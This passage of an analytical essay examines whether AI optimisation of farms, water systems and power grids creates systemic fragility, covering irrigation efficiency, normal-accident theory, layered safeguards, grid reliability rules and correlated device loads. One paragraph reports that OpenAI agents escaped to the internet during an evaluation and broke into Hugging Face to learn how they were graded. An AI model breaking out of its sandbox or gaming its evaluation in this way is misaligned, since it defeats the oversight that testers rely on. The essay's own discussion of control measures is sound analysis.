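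An optimiser can cause this kind of fragility while its results look good. Suppose a district can grow two crops. Crop A yields 10 tonnes per field in a normal year and 2 in a drought, while crop B yields 7 in either. If there is a drought one year in ten, A averages 9.2 tonnes and B averages 7. A district that plants half its fields with each gets 8.1 tonnes per field on average and 4.5 in a drought. Software that maximises average yield will recommend planting crop A everywhere. The average then rises to 9.2 tonnes, but the yield in a drought falls from 4.5 tonnes to 2. In the nine years out of ten without a drought, the records will show only an improvement.

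AI's role in this argument is mainly economic. Early studies suggested that automation is most profitable on large farms, which gives owners a reason to merge holdings and simplify the landscape. Galaz and colleagues think this could happen even though smaller farms tend to be more productive and richer in species over long periods. Farmers may also lose local knowledge that earlier generations built up and that sensors do not record. Each of these steps is plausible, but farms were growing larger and simpler long before they used AI, so working out how much AI adds would require careful comparison.

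### Normal accidents

The idea that shocks will spread through connected farms draws heavily on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. He developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and he summarises it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. The theory applies to systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Tightly coupled systems have little slack, so work cannot wait, there is only one way to do it, and a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. In systems with both properties, small failures will occasionally combine and defeat the safeguards. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, although they may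 be very rare.

At Three Mile Island, four things went wrong. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a new safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them separately, but the combination produced readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse, and over half of the core melted.

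Optimisation could make a system's interactions more complex and its parts more tightly coupled. Connecting farms to a shared platform creates new ways for problems on one farm to reach another, and running with smaller stocks and less spare capacity tightens the coupling. Perrow notes that operators often need tight coupling to get the most economical results. He contrasts Canada's CANDU reactors, which are reportedly safer and more forgiving, with the more efficient type that the United States adopted. This example counts against the suggestion that efficiency does harm mainly in living systems, because a reactor is a highly engineered system.

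He also describes a dilemma that automation could worsen. A tightly coupled system needs fast decisions from the centre, where somebody can see the whole system. But it also needs people near the equipment to make decisions on the spot when parts interact unexpectedly, because only they can make sense of what is happening. Software that manages a hundred farms from one platform is well suited to making fast central decisions. If it also replaces the farmers who would have noticed something odd, nobody is left to make the local decisions.

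Even so, the theory fits farms and water systems badly. Perrow's chart of systems includes universities, mines and nuclear plants but not farms. An arable field usually has slack, since a farmer can sow a few days late or replace a broken pump before the crop dies. Many water networks have tanks and reservoirs that give staff time to respond. The chart does include dams, which Perrow classes as tightly coupled but linear. Engineers can understand how one failure in a dam leads to the next, and accidents usually result from the preventable failure of a single component.

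A deeper problem is that a normal accident begins with failures, but fertiliser can run off a thousand fields, or an aquifer can sink a little each year, without anything failing. The damage is a by-product of normal operation. Safety engineers have a broader idea of accidents that covers some of these cases. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that accidents can also happen when working components interact in unsafe ways.

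Perrow's theory suits some parts of farming and water management better. Ag Proud's *Animal agriculture awaits normal accidents when it comes to biosecurity* describes most commercial livestock farming as complex and tightly coupled. Animals move through it on a just-in-time schedule, so a disease that stops them at one stage soon disrupts the rest. Another encyclopedia entry, *Normal Accidents*, describes how Lake Peigneur in Louisiana drained in seven hours, without killing anyone. The lake, an oil rig and a mine were closely linked, but the people running the separate operations did not understand the links and hardly communicated. Companies could repeat that mistake with software if, for instance, their controllers all drew on one small reservoir without sharing their plans.

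Perrow concluded that people should abandon, scale back or redesign the most dangerous of these systems. Dulac and colleagues consider him too pessimistic. He argues that safety measures cause new accidents by adding complexity, but they think the only engineering measure he considers is redundancy, which means adding backups. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and decouple parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart. A farming region could do something similar by using several separate platforms and storing more water, though this would make it somewhat less efficient. Perrow says that almost all the systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have since become less so, which suggests that people often correct the problem. He adds that the number of risky systems has nevertheless grown, and that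 competition and deregulation seem to be increasing the pressure to produce, which makes small failures more likely.

### The irrigation-efficiency paradox

The best-supported case of efficiency harming an environmental system comes from irrigation, which accounts for about 70% of the water people extract worldwide. Governments spend billions of dollars subsidising equipment such as sprinklers and drip lines, hoping that farmers will leave more water for cities and rivers. Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *The paradox of irrigation efficiency*, write that substantial evidence has long shown that this rarely happens.

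The explanation is the difference between withdrawing water and consuming it. A farm withdraws water when it takes it from a river or aquifer. It consumes only the part that evaporates, passes through the plants into the air or leaves in the harvest. The rest drains back to the river or seeps into the ground, where others can use it.

Suppose a farm withdraws 100 units, consumes 60 and returns 40. After an optimisation project, it withdraws 90, consumes 80 and returns 10. Withdrawals have fallen by 10%, and the share of the water that reaches the crop has risen from 60% to 89%. But consumption has risen by a third. If $F$ is the flow that reaches the farm, $W$ the amount withdrawn, $R$ the amount returned and $C$ the amount consumed, the flow left for everyone downstream is

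$$F - W + R = F - C$$

so only consumption matters to them. With 200 units arriving from upstream, the figures are as follows.

| | Withdrawn | Consumed | Returned | Left downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 100 | 60 | 40 | 140 |
| After, with consumption up | 90 | 80 | 10 | 120 |
| After, with consumption unchanged | 70 | 60 | 10 | 140 |

In the last row, the farmer grows no more than before and withdraws 30 units less, but downstream users get no extra water, because those 30 units used to drain back. A project like this saves water only if the old return flow went somewhere it couldn't be used, such as the sea or a salty aquifer.

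In practice, water consumption often rises when irrigation becomes more efficient. According to Water Source's *Research shows irrigation efficiency projects actually lead to more water use*, Grafton's team found that greater efficiency can increase water consumption per hectare and groundwater pumping, partly because existing crops use more. Uneven watering leaves some plants short of water, and better equipment gives them all they can use. A farmer who seems to have water to spare may also irrigate another field. Grafton, Perry and Williams warn in *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency* that when rivers run lower and aquifers refill less, this can impose very large costs on other users and threaten life along the rivers.

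This evidence concerns irrigation equipment and farmers' incentives, not machine learning. Sprinklers and drip lines work the same way whatever opens the valve. A learned controller designed to get the most crop from each unit of water withdrawn would probably raise consumption too, but that is an inference from the arithmetic. Testing it would require measuring consumption across a whole river basin before and after farms adopted the software. The evidence that farmers used precision technology to spread more nitrogen is somewhat closer to the claim about AI, although such technology need not involve machine learning.

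### What Galaz and others added in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Galaz published *Dark Machines*, a book on how AI and automation are changing the living planet. The Beijer Institute, one of the institutes where he works, describes it as posing a choice between letting AI "accelerate the loss of resilience" and acting forcefully to change its direction. People have that choice only if they are still in charge. In an article the Beijer Institute (2025) published in August, Galaz says the industry's self-regulation is not enough, and that laws and economic pressure will have to make the industry measure and shrink its ecological footprint.

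*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025), another of his publications from that year, is much more hopeful. It reviewed more than 8,500 academic publications and concluded that AI could greatly speed up research on sustainability. Its chapter on risks concentrates on AI's own use of energy, water and materials, on biased or invented outputs, and on gaps in data. The chapter does not discuss the earlier paper's arguments about cascades or about efficiency and resilience. The freshwater chapter mentions optimised irrigation as a useful application and lists opaque models, scarce measurements and data centres' water use among the drawbacks, but leaves out the irrigation paradox. Google DeepMind helped fund the work and employs two of the contributors, but the omissions are more simply explained by the publication's subject, which is AI as a research method rather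 than software that runs farms. The publication adds no field evidence for the claim that optimisation makes ecosystems fragile.

Pérez-Ortiz develops that claim and explicitly separates it from the fear of losing control. AI safety researchers mainly study whether systems do what people intend, whereas she asks what happens when many people carry out those intentions at once. For example, a drone can reduce pesticide use on the field where it flies. But if only large farms can afford such drones, the drones may also help those farms replace smaller ones and spread the single-crop farming that needs so much pesticide.

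Her central claim is that AI optimised for efficiency or another narrow goal is more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it when applied to what planners call wicked problems, unless its designers explicitly consider the long-term effects on the whole system. In a wicked problem, people disagree about the goal and every intervention changes the situation. Conserving a forest is an example, unlike turning the turbines in a wind farm to get the most power.

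She calls the claim falsifiable and proposes comparing conventional systems with ones built on her principles. That comparison could show that her approach works better, but not that conventional systems do more harm than good. Researchers would need places that use no AI to test that, a baseline she recommends elsewhere in the paper. Her clearest figures come from transport. Self-driving technology cuts a car's emissions in operation by an average of 21%, but self-driving electric cars may cause about 8% more emissions than ordinary ones once manufacturing, new infrastructure and extra travel are included. The estimates of extra travel that she cites range from 2% to 47%, so it is uncertain whether the technology raises or lowers emissions overall.

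### Whether to blame the software or the rules

A sceptic can accept the irrigation paradox and the loss of species and still deny that AI is the cause. The sceptic would say that people chose a poor objective or failed to set a legal limit, and that a farmer with a hand-operated valve would have done the same damage. The two invented examples support this view. If the district with two crops required at least 4 tonnes per field in a drought, the same software would assign 60% of the fields to crop A and 40% to crop B, for an average of 8.3 tonnes, which is better than the even split.

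For irrigation, Grafton and colleagues call for a cap on extractions and proper measurement and accounting of water. A limit of 90 units on withdrawals would not have stopped the invented farm from consuming 80. To hold consumption at 60 with the new equipment, a regulator would have to set the limit at 70, which it could work out only by knowing that 10 units returned to the river. None of these remedies requires anyone to give up the software.

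This objection is largely right about where the damage starts, but it is less convincing as reassurance because people may not know which limits to set. The district could protect itself because people knew the yields in a drought. In a real ecosystem, people may not discover that they needed a particular insect or soil fungus until it has gone.

Defenders of the systemic-risk view can also reply that automation pursues the same poor objective faster and in more places. Suppose each farm that converts to optimised irrigation takes an extra 20 units of water a year from a river, a wetland downstream dries out once these extra withdrawals reach 5,000 units a year, and a government needs eight years to agree on a cap. If 25 farms convert each year, the extra withdrawals reach 4,000 units a year by the time the government agrees on the cap, and the wetland survives. If 100 farms convert each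 year, the wetland dries out after two and a half years. The objective and the law are the same in both cases, and only the speed of adoption differs. If the drying is a regime shift, the cap will not bring the wetland back.

Pérez-Ortiz supports this reply with research on information technology in poorer countries, which found that technology multiplies existing trends, speeding up progress where conditions are good and widening disparities where they are not. She also notes that the American poverty rate has not fallen since 1970 despite decades of digital innovation. This is weak evidence that technology multiplies existing trends, because we would see the same result if it had no effect on poverty.

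How much the reply matters depends on how fast adoption is, and the share of American farms using precision agriculture fell between 2023 and 2025. Automation can speed up a correction. If a thousand farms use one supplier's software, the supplier might be able to change their irrigation targets overnight, while persuading a thousand farmers could take years. Somebody would still need the authority to order the change and enough data to choose the right target. Grafton and colleagues report that decision-makers have typically not known or understood how important it is to account for water across a whole basin.

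## The view that engineering and regulation contain the risk

Engineers and regulators already have authority over dams, power stations and water mains, and many people expect them to handle learned controllers in much the same way. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which had sweeping effects but left people in charge. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

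### Slow adoption where errors are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and using those products. They think most benefits and risks come from use, and that use spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about individuals using predictions, such as estimates of criminal or insurance risk. Most used decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs.

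Their main reason is safety, because complex models are hard to test under every condition they will meet. Epic, a health-software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the illness. The chiller trials had a similar problem, with predictions that were accurate but uninformative.

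The slow and patchy adoption of AI in environmental systems mostly fits this account. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against counting everyone who has access to AI as a user. In a 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they discuss a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI. That included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Claims about utilities need the same care. The trade publication Utility Dive lists forecasting and managing trees near power lines among utilities' uses of deep learning in 2026, but it also lists adjusting customers' demand and coordinating small generators, which are much closer to control.

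Slow adoption does not answer the concern of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose influence gradually. A utility that automates one pump a year will eventually have automated them all. A slow pace helps only if people use the time to find and fix faults, which Narayanan and Kapoor think they usually do. After the stock-market crash of May 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies skimped on safety until regulation made them bear the cost of accidents.

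They add that carelessness can be bad for business. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which tested cautiously, has done better than Cruise, which was more aggressive and lost its licence. This argument doesn't apply well to a city's waterworks, because customers cannot switch to a safer supplier. But a monopoly also has no rival forcing it to automate faster, which weakens the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues emphasise. Both how careful a waterworks is and how fast it automates therefore depend heavily on the regulator.

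Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer the counterexample of social media, where regulators have been slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. A burst water main is like a car crash because everyone can see it and investigators can usually find the cause. A falling water table is more like social media, because hundreds of farms may contribute and each can blame the others or the weather. The historical examples are therefore good evidence that people will correct accidents, but much weaker evidence that they will correct slow ecological damage.

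They also respond to Kasirzadeh, whose interest in accumulating harms they share. They say her account still relies heavily on attackers, while they worry about companies and governments using AI in their own interests. They expect the results to be extremely serious but probably not existential, though they don't argue for that last judgement at any length.

### Control that does not depend on good behaviour

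Many AI safety researchers work on alignment, changing an AI system so that it does what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on control, the limits that people impose on a system from outside. For example, a valve that physically cannot open more than halfway will stay within that limit however the software controlling it was trained and however capable that software becomes. In the 2025 guide they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

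Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because they think the person will usually end up approving everything unread, or the business will go to a less careful competitor. The Google operators' request to drop the approval step fits this prediction well. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, continuous monitoring, automatic shutdowns, reversible actions, and access to only the equipment a task requires. They point to nuclear reactors, where people run the plant and narrow automatic tools do the work that is too fast for people.

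Events in 2026 made them less confident. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in the newsletter that September, argued that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But it conceded that the original essay had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. Narayanan had sounded more confident in his slides for a World Bank conference, which summed up preparations for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track".

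A program that chooses pump speeds lacks the tools and abilities of those agents, so the incident is weak evidence of what such a program might do. It is more worrying as evidence about organisations. If a rich AI company left out safeguards that its own engineers could have installed, a small water utility with two technicians might do so too. Narayanan and Kapoor find it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. The same reassurance applies to infrastructure only if somebody is watching for similar warning signs there.

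Attackers are a separate problem, because they don't have to wait for cautious organisations to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), and list power grids among systems that are poorly defended and at real risk. They would rather strengthen those systems than restrict AI models. For example, governments could pay experts to probe utilities' defences and reward people who report weaknesses. But they also call the American government's record on this kind of work underwhelming, so their optimism relies on institutions they think perform badly.

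### Four layers at a pumping station

The engineering case is easier to judge from a single machine. Suppose software chooses the pressure in a water main every few minutes so as to use as little electricity as possible. Customers need at least 2 bar and the pipe can safely take 10. An engineer who does not trust the software might protect the main as follows:

1. **Hard limits.** An ordinary controller at the station accepts only settings between 3 and 6 bar, and lets the pressure change by no more than half a bar a minute. The limits are stored on that controller, where the software cannot edit them.
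2. **An independent trip.** A pressure switch with its own sensor and wiring cuts power to the pump at 8 bar, whatever caused the rise.
3. **A fallback controller.** If the software stops responding or sends an impossible value, the old fixed schedule takes over. The station uses more electricity, but the water keeps flowing.
4. **Staged trials.** At first the software runs without a connection to the pump, while engineers compare its choices with what the old schedule did. It then controls one pump at quiet times with someone watching, then the whole station, and only later other stations.

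Google's data-centre system had versions of most of these. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will insist on something like the fourth layer anyway, because nobody will trust a system with important tasks until it has worked on minor ones. The sepsis tool shows that a product can pass such tests and still fail.

Layers are powerful because their failure rates multiply. If the software asks for a dangerous pressure $f$ times a year, the hard limits fail to stop it with probability $p_1$ and the trip fails with probability $p_2$, the main reaches that pressure

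$$f \times p_1 \times p_2$$

times a year. With one dangerous request a year, limits that fail one time in 10 and a trip that fails one time in 100, this happens once in 1,000 years. The formula is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that, to save money, the station uses one sensor for both, and that this sensor reads too low on 2% of the occasions when it matters. Neither layer works on those occasions, and the expected interval drops from 1,000 years to about 48.

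Independent trips are also a good defence against correlated failure. Suppose a faulty update removes the hard limits at 1,000 such stations and requests a dangerous pressure at all of them on the same day. If every station has its own trip, about ten mains will be over-pressurised, which would be serious, but the water companies could probably cope. If the update can also switch off the trips, all 1,000 mains will be over-pressurised. An engineer can check which case applies to a real network by tracing its wiring and access rights.

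A pressure switch won't trip when an aquifer sinks, but regulators can set limits that serve the same purpose. Some English licences for taking water from rivers include a "hands-off flow", the level below which the holder has to stop. A rule like that works whether a farmer or a learned controller opens the valve, and it could have protected the wetland in the previous section's invented example if someone had written it in time.

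### The loss of any one component

Power grids also have a protection that covers the whole network, called the N−1 rule. If $N$ components are in service, the system must keep working after the sudden loss of any one of them, such as a large generator or a transmission line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory reliability standards, bases its planning rules on this test, and European grid law has an equivalent.

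For power lines, the rule can be written as a condition on every line $l$ and every other line $k$ that might fail:

$$f_l + d_{l,k}\, f_k \le F_l$$

Here $f_l$ and $f_k$ are the flows on lines $l$ and $k$ before line $k$ fails, with both lines carrying power in the same direction. $F_l$ is the most that line $l$ can carry, and $d_{l,k}$ is the share of line $k$'s flow that shifts to line $l$. Suppose two parallel lines can carry 1,000 megawatts (MW) each, and all of one line's flow shifts to the other if it fails. The condition then limits the pair to 1,000 MW together, although they could physically carry 2,000 MW. Control-room software repeats this kind of calculation every few minutes for a long list of possible losses. After a real loss, operators must adjust the system so that it could survive another.

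The reserve rule addresses part of the worry about efficiency. An optimiser that used the idle 1,000 MW would break the rule, so the slack remains however good the software is at finding savings. Kroposki's slides on AI in grid operations, from the American energy laboratory NLR, connect compliance with NERC's criteria to a "commitment to resilience". They list this alongside other habits of careful organisations, including deference to experts and a reluctance to oversimplify. No comparable rule keeps a share of farmland's capacity in reserve.

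### What refusing automation would cost

Some automation on a grid is unavoidable because people are too slow. The frequency of the current stays at 50 hertz (60 in North America) only while generation matches demand. If a grid suddenly loses a fraction $p$ of its generation, the frequency $f$ starts to change at a rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,p}{2H}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines could supply its full output. Take a 50-hertz grid that loses 5% of its generation. With $H$ at 5 seconds, the frequency would fall by one hertz in 4 seconds if nothing responded. With $H$ at 2 seconds, it would take 1.6. Solar panels and batteries have no heavy spinning parts, so $H$ tends to fall as they replace conventional power stations, and less time remains for a response.

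No operator can diagnose a fault and act on it in 1.6 seconds, but relays and local controllers following fixed rules can, and they did so long before machine learning. Grids therefore need automation to respond quickly enough, but the need for speed doesn't establish how much of that automation must use machine learning.

The case for learning software depends more on the number of devices and on uncertainty. One person can telephone ten large power stations, but approving every instruction to 10,000 household batteries would take 2,000 people if each approval took a minute and the instructions changed every five minutes. It is more sensible for one person to approve the overall plan and for software to divide it among the batteries, which is close to the supervision Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

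Grid organisations also expect benefits from AI. ERCOT writes that machine learning could give its operators real-time recommendations, helping them make faster, better-informed decisions when conditions change suddenly. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a submission to the US Department of Energy, discusses how AI could support reliability while the grid changes rapidly. Utilities have told Utility Dive that AI is helping them deal with threats to reliability as demand grows. These are mostly expectations rather than measured results, and they come from organisations with an interest in the technology.

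Better forecasting can reduce the amount of standby plant a grid needs. Suppose a grid's wind power forecasts have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1,000 MW, and the operator keeps three times that amount, or 3,000 MW, in reserve. If machine learning cuts the typical error to 800 MW, the operator can keep 2,400 MW in reserve and avoid the emissions of 600 MW of standby plant, as well as the cost it would pay every year if it refused the software.

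Suppose the operator closes the 600 MW, and unusual weather then makes the forecasts as poor as they used to be. If the errors follow a normal distribution, shortfalls larger than the reserve would occur at a rate of about 72 hours a year instead of 12. The operator can avoid this by keeping some of the spare plant until the software has run through several bad winters. That gives up part of the saving but still costs less than refusing the software.

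### Laws and official guidance in late 2026

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies that supply such systems must manage the systems' risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, including a way to stop the system. The Act lets these companies assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

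These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. The official reason was that technical standards and inspection bodies were not ready. As of late 2026, the law's main obligations for AI in waterworks and power grids therefore do not yet apply.

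Even then the rules will leave gaps. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the amendment clarifies a grace period for existing systems. The 2024 text exempts a high-risk system already on the market before the deadline until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Daily retraining would probably not count as a design change. A private utility could therefore install a controller in 2027 and run it for many years outside these rules.

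The word "safety" matters more because, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out, the Act does not classify every AI system in these sectors as high-risk. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, and gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. A program that sets the pressure to save electricity might not qualify, although lawyers could argue that its failure would endanger people. Annex III does not list farming or forestry at all. The Act does require suppliers of high-risk systems to report incidents that seriously harm the environment, which is more than most of the voluntary AI principles that Galaz's team searched do.

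American guidance is broader, covering optimisation software as well as safety devices, but it is voluntary. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies warn that a model can drift away from the process it represents, and that AI can lead staff or systems to bypass safety procedures. They advise owners to understand the technology, consider whether a task needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

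Grid-reliability bodies have the most legal power, since NERC can penalise companies that break its standards. The standards mostly concern how the grid performs, so a utility cannot excuse an overloaded line by blaming its AI. Work on AI itself has been milder. Texas RE (2026), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, briefed the industry on AI, presenting it as applied statistics that supports human decisions, with a validation step before real-time use. New York state regulators went further and audited utilities' use of AI. They found that its increasing use creates new risks for critical infrastructure, and Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that they saw a danger in "growing dependency".

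### Approving systems one at a time

A critic could accept all these safeguards and still object that they examine only one system, or one owner, at a time. Suppose the largest power station on a grid produces 1,400 MW, and the operator keeps enough reserve to cover its loss. A company also sells home batteries that can each deliver 5 kW, and its software controls 300,000 of them. Each battery is too small to matter to the grid, and an inspector would be right to approve it. Together they can deliver 1,500 MW, so if a faulty update stopped them all at full output, the grid would lose more power than if its largest station failed. If the update switched them from full discharge to full charge, the change would be 3,000 MW.

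Defenders can reply that grid operators study the whole network instead of relying on separate approvals. They do this when a large plant applies to connect, when they plan for future years, and every few minutes in the control room. NERC also reviews the condition of the North American grid every year. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC found in its 2026 review that the grid performed reliably in 2025, but that new risks were reducing the margin for error. NERC added that the industry needs to get better at anticipating and modelling these risks.

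This reply largely works for failures that operators already study. The N−1 rule covers the loss of a power station whether AI or lightning causes it. The home batteries are harder to cover because a study normally lists physical components, and a shared supplier is not one of them. The operator may not know where the batteries are, since from the control room they can look like a slight fall in demand.

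Engineers could extend the existing method to cover this case. An operator could treat everything that one company can update at once as a single component, and either hold enough reserve to cover its loss or limit how much of it may change at a time. If the battery company had to install each update in ten batches, a day apart, a fault would remove 150 MW at first, and the company could then halt the update. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn about relying on a single AI model, and compare the risk to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The operator would need a register of which software controls which equipment, and someone would have to make companies supply this information.

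System-wide studies are much less common outside electricity. A water company usually has a model of its own pipes, but the river it draws on also supplies farms, factories and other towns, so the company's model cannot replace the basin-wide accounts that Grafton and colleagues call for. Oversight of fertiliser is even weaker where no one has a duty to add up what every farm applies. The critic's objection is therefore much stronger for rivers and farmland than for power grids. A grid operator also learns within seconds when supply and demand don't match, whereas people who share an aquifer may need years of measurements to discover they are taking too much.

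## Do many small automated actions cancel out or add up?

A single home battery switching off at an odd moment makes no difference to a power grid. Whether 300,000 batteries do depends mainly on how closely they act together. Statisticians measure this with correlation, which is 0 when two quantities vary independently and 1 when they always rise and fall in step. Even a very weak correlation can matter a great deal in a large group.

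### The variance of a total

Suppose that $N$ devices each draw a load that varies around its average with variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair of devices has the same correlation $\rho$. The variance of the total load is the sum of the $N$ separate variances, plus $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{total}) = N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2 = N\sigma^2\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

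If 100,000 devices have independent loads, each with a standard deviation of 1 kW, most of the ups and downs cancel and the total load has a standard deviation of about 0.32 MW, which is trivial for a grid. If the correlation between loads is 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about 32 MW, a hundred times as much. If the loads are perfectly correlated, it is 100 MW.

A correlation of 0.1 is so weak that somebody watching two of the devices would probably think they were unrelated. Yet in a group this large, a correlation of only 0.00001 doubles the variance of the total, because there are nearly ten billion ordered pairs. The gap between independent and correlated devices widens as more are added. A million independent devices vary by 1 MW in total, while a million with a correlation of 0.1 vary by about 316 MW.

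Devices can also offset one another. A variance cannot be negative, so $\rho$ cannot fall below $-1/(N-1)$, which for 100,000 devices is about −0.00001. At that value the total is constant. Such complete cancellation rarely happens by chance. Software would have to arrange it, for instance by making one car wait to charge until another had finished.

The formula covers variation around the average, not the average itself. If every device draws 0.1 kW more than planners expected, the total rises by 10 MW, however correlated the devices are. The farms that each spread a little too much nitrogen harm the lake in the same way, so making them less alike would not help.

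The correlation can also change from one second to the next. Devices that have acted independently for years may all respond to the same dip in voltage. An engineer who estimated $\rho$ from ordinary days would get a figure close to 0, which would be too low during such a dip, when the correlation matters most.

### Thermostats that start at six

Household heating is a clear example of devices acting together although nobody meant them to. Lee and Zhang studied it in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (Applied Energy, 2022). They used winter records from more than 2,200 homes in New York State, according to Nanowerk's *Smart thermostats inadvertently strain electric power grids* (2022), which reprints an announcement from Cornell University, where Zhang is a professor. The owners had volunteered their ecobee thermostat data. Lee's code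 for the study, *smart-heat*, analyses how the thermostats' operation changes heating demand.

Many of these thermostats let a home cool down at night and, by default, start warming it again before dawn. This saves the owner money. But if hundreds of homes start heating at 6:00, demand on the grid peaks at 6:05, about an hour before daylight in a New York winter, while solar panels are still producing nothing. The paper found that the schedules raised peak demand by nearly 50%, according to the Cornell text quoted in Slashdot's *Smart Thermostats Inadvertently Strain Electric Power Grids* (2022). Days with a high heating peak also became more frequent.

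The 50% figure is a warning about electric heating. Zhang told Utility Dive that he was not saying New York's grid already had the problem, because few homes had heat pumps. People who volunteer their thermostat data may also run their homes differently from their neighbours. The study is good evidence that a default setting can synchronise heating in thousands of households, but weaker evidence of how large a future peak would be.

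Coordinating such devices to help the grid can also cause surges. An air conditioner typically switches on when a room reaches the top of a narrow temperature band, and off when the room reaches the bottom. In a large group, each machine is at a different point in its cycle, so the total load is nearly constant. A command sent to all of them can bring their cycles into step. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) describes a simulation in which raising every thermostat from 20 to 21 °C at once made the total load swing widely for several hours.

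*Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012) reports a similar simulation in which an operator switches off a group of machines for ten minutes, cutting their combined load from 60 MW to zero. When the machines are allowed to run again, many rooms are too warm, so more machines than usual start at once and the load climbs above 100 MW. An operator who switched them off to get through a power shortage could therefore face a worse shortage ten minutes later.

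Coordination can still be useful despite these surges. A trial described in Users TCP's *Improving uptake of smart thermostats (CA)* (2024) indicated that utilities can use smart thermostats to reliably shift demand away from peak hours. The simulations suggest that how a utility ends such an event matters as much as how it starts one.

### Germany's 50.2-hertz rule

German technical rules once required small generators, including rooftop solar panels, to disconnect from the grid if its frequency reached 50.2 hertz, as FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) explains. (FNN is a German forum that writes technical rules for power networks.) The rule seemed sensible because the frequency rises above its normal 50 hertz when generation exceeds demand. A single rooftop system that disconnected would help the grid slightly.

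By 2011, Germany had too many rooftop solar systems for them all to switch off safely at once. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), cites a finding that about 9 gigawatts (GW) of solar power could switch off abruptly if the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz on a sunny day. The reserve for the whole connected European grid could make up for at most 3 GW. The surplus of power would have become a shortage within moments, possibly with blackouts.

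The panels had no common owner and exchanged no messages, but they shared a frequency limit set by the people responsible for keeping the grid safe. The same ministry page describes a matching problem at low frequency. If the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would disconnect when the grid needed them most.

This case is reassuring in one respect, because engineers found both problems through studies rather than through a collapse. But the rule had been harmless when solar panels were rare, and it became dangerous only because more were installed, without anyone making a new mistake.

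### Data centres that left the grid together

In Virginia, a similar problem was discovered only when it happened. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed. Such lines are set to reconnect automatically after a fault, because many faults clear within a moment. In this case there were three attempts from each end, some of them staggered. Nearby customers therefore experienced six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

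A data centre's batteries take over during a voltage dip, and the site normally returns to grid power soon afterwards. Some of the data centres also counted dips. Typically, three within a minute switched the site to its backup supply until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and around 1,260 MW of demand left the grid for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres. The utility's own equipment had not disconnected any of them.

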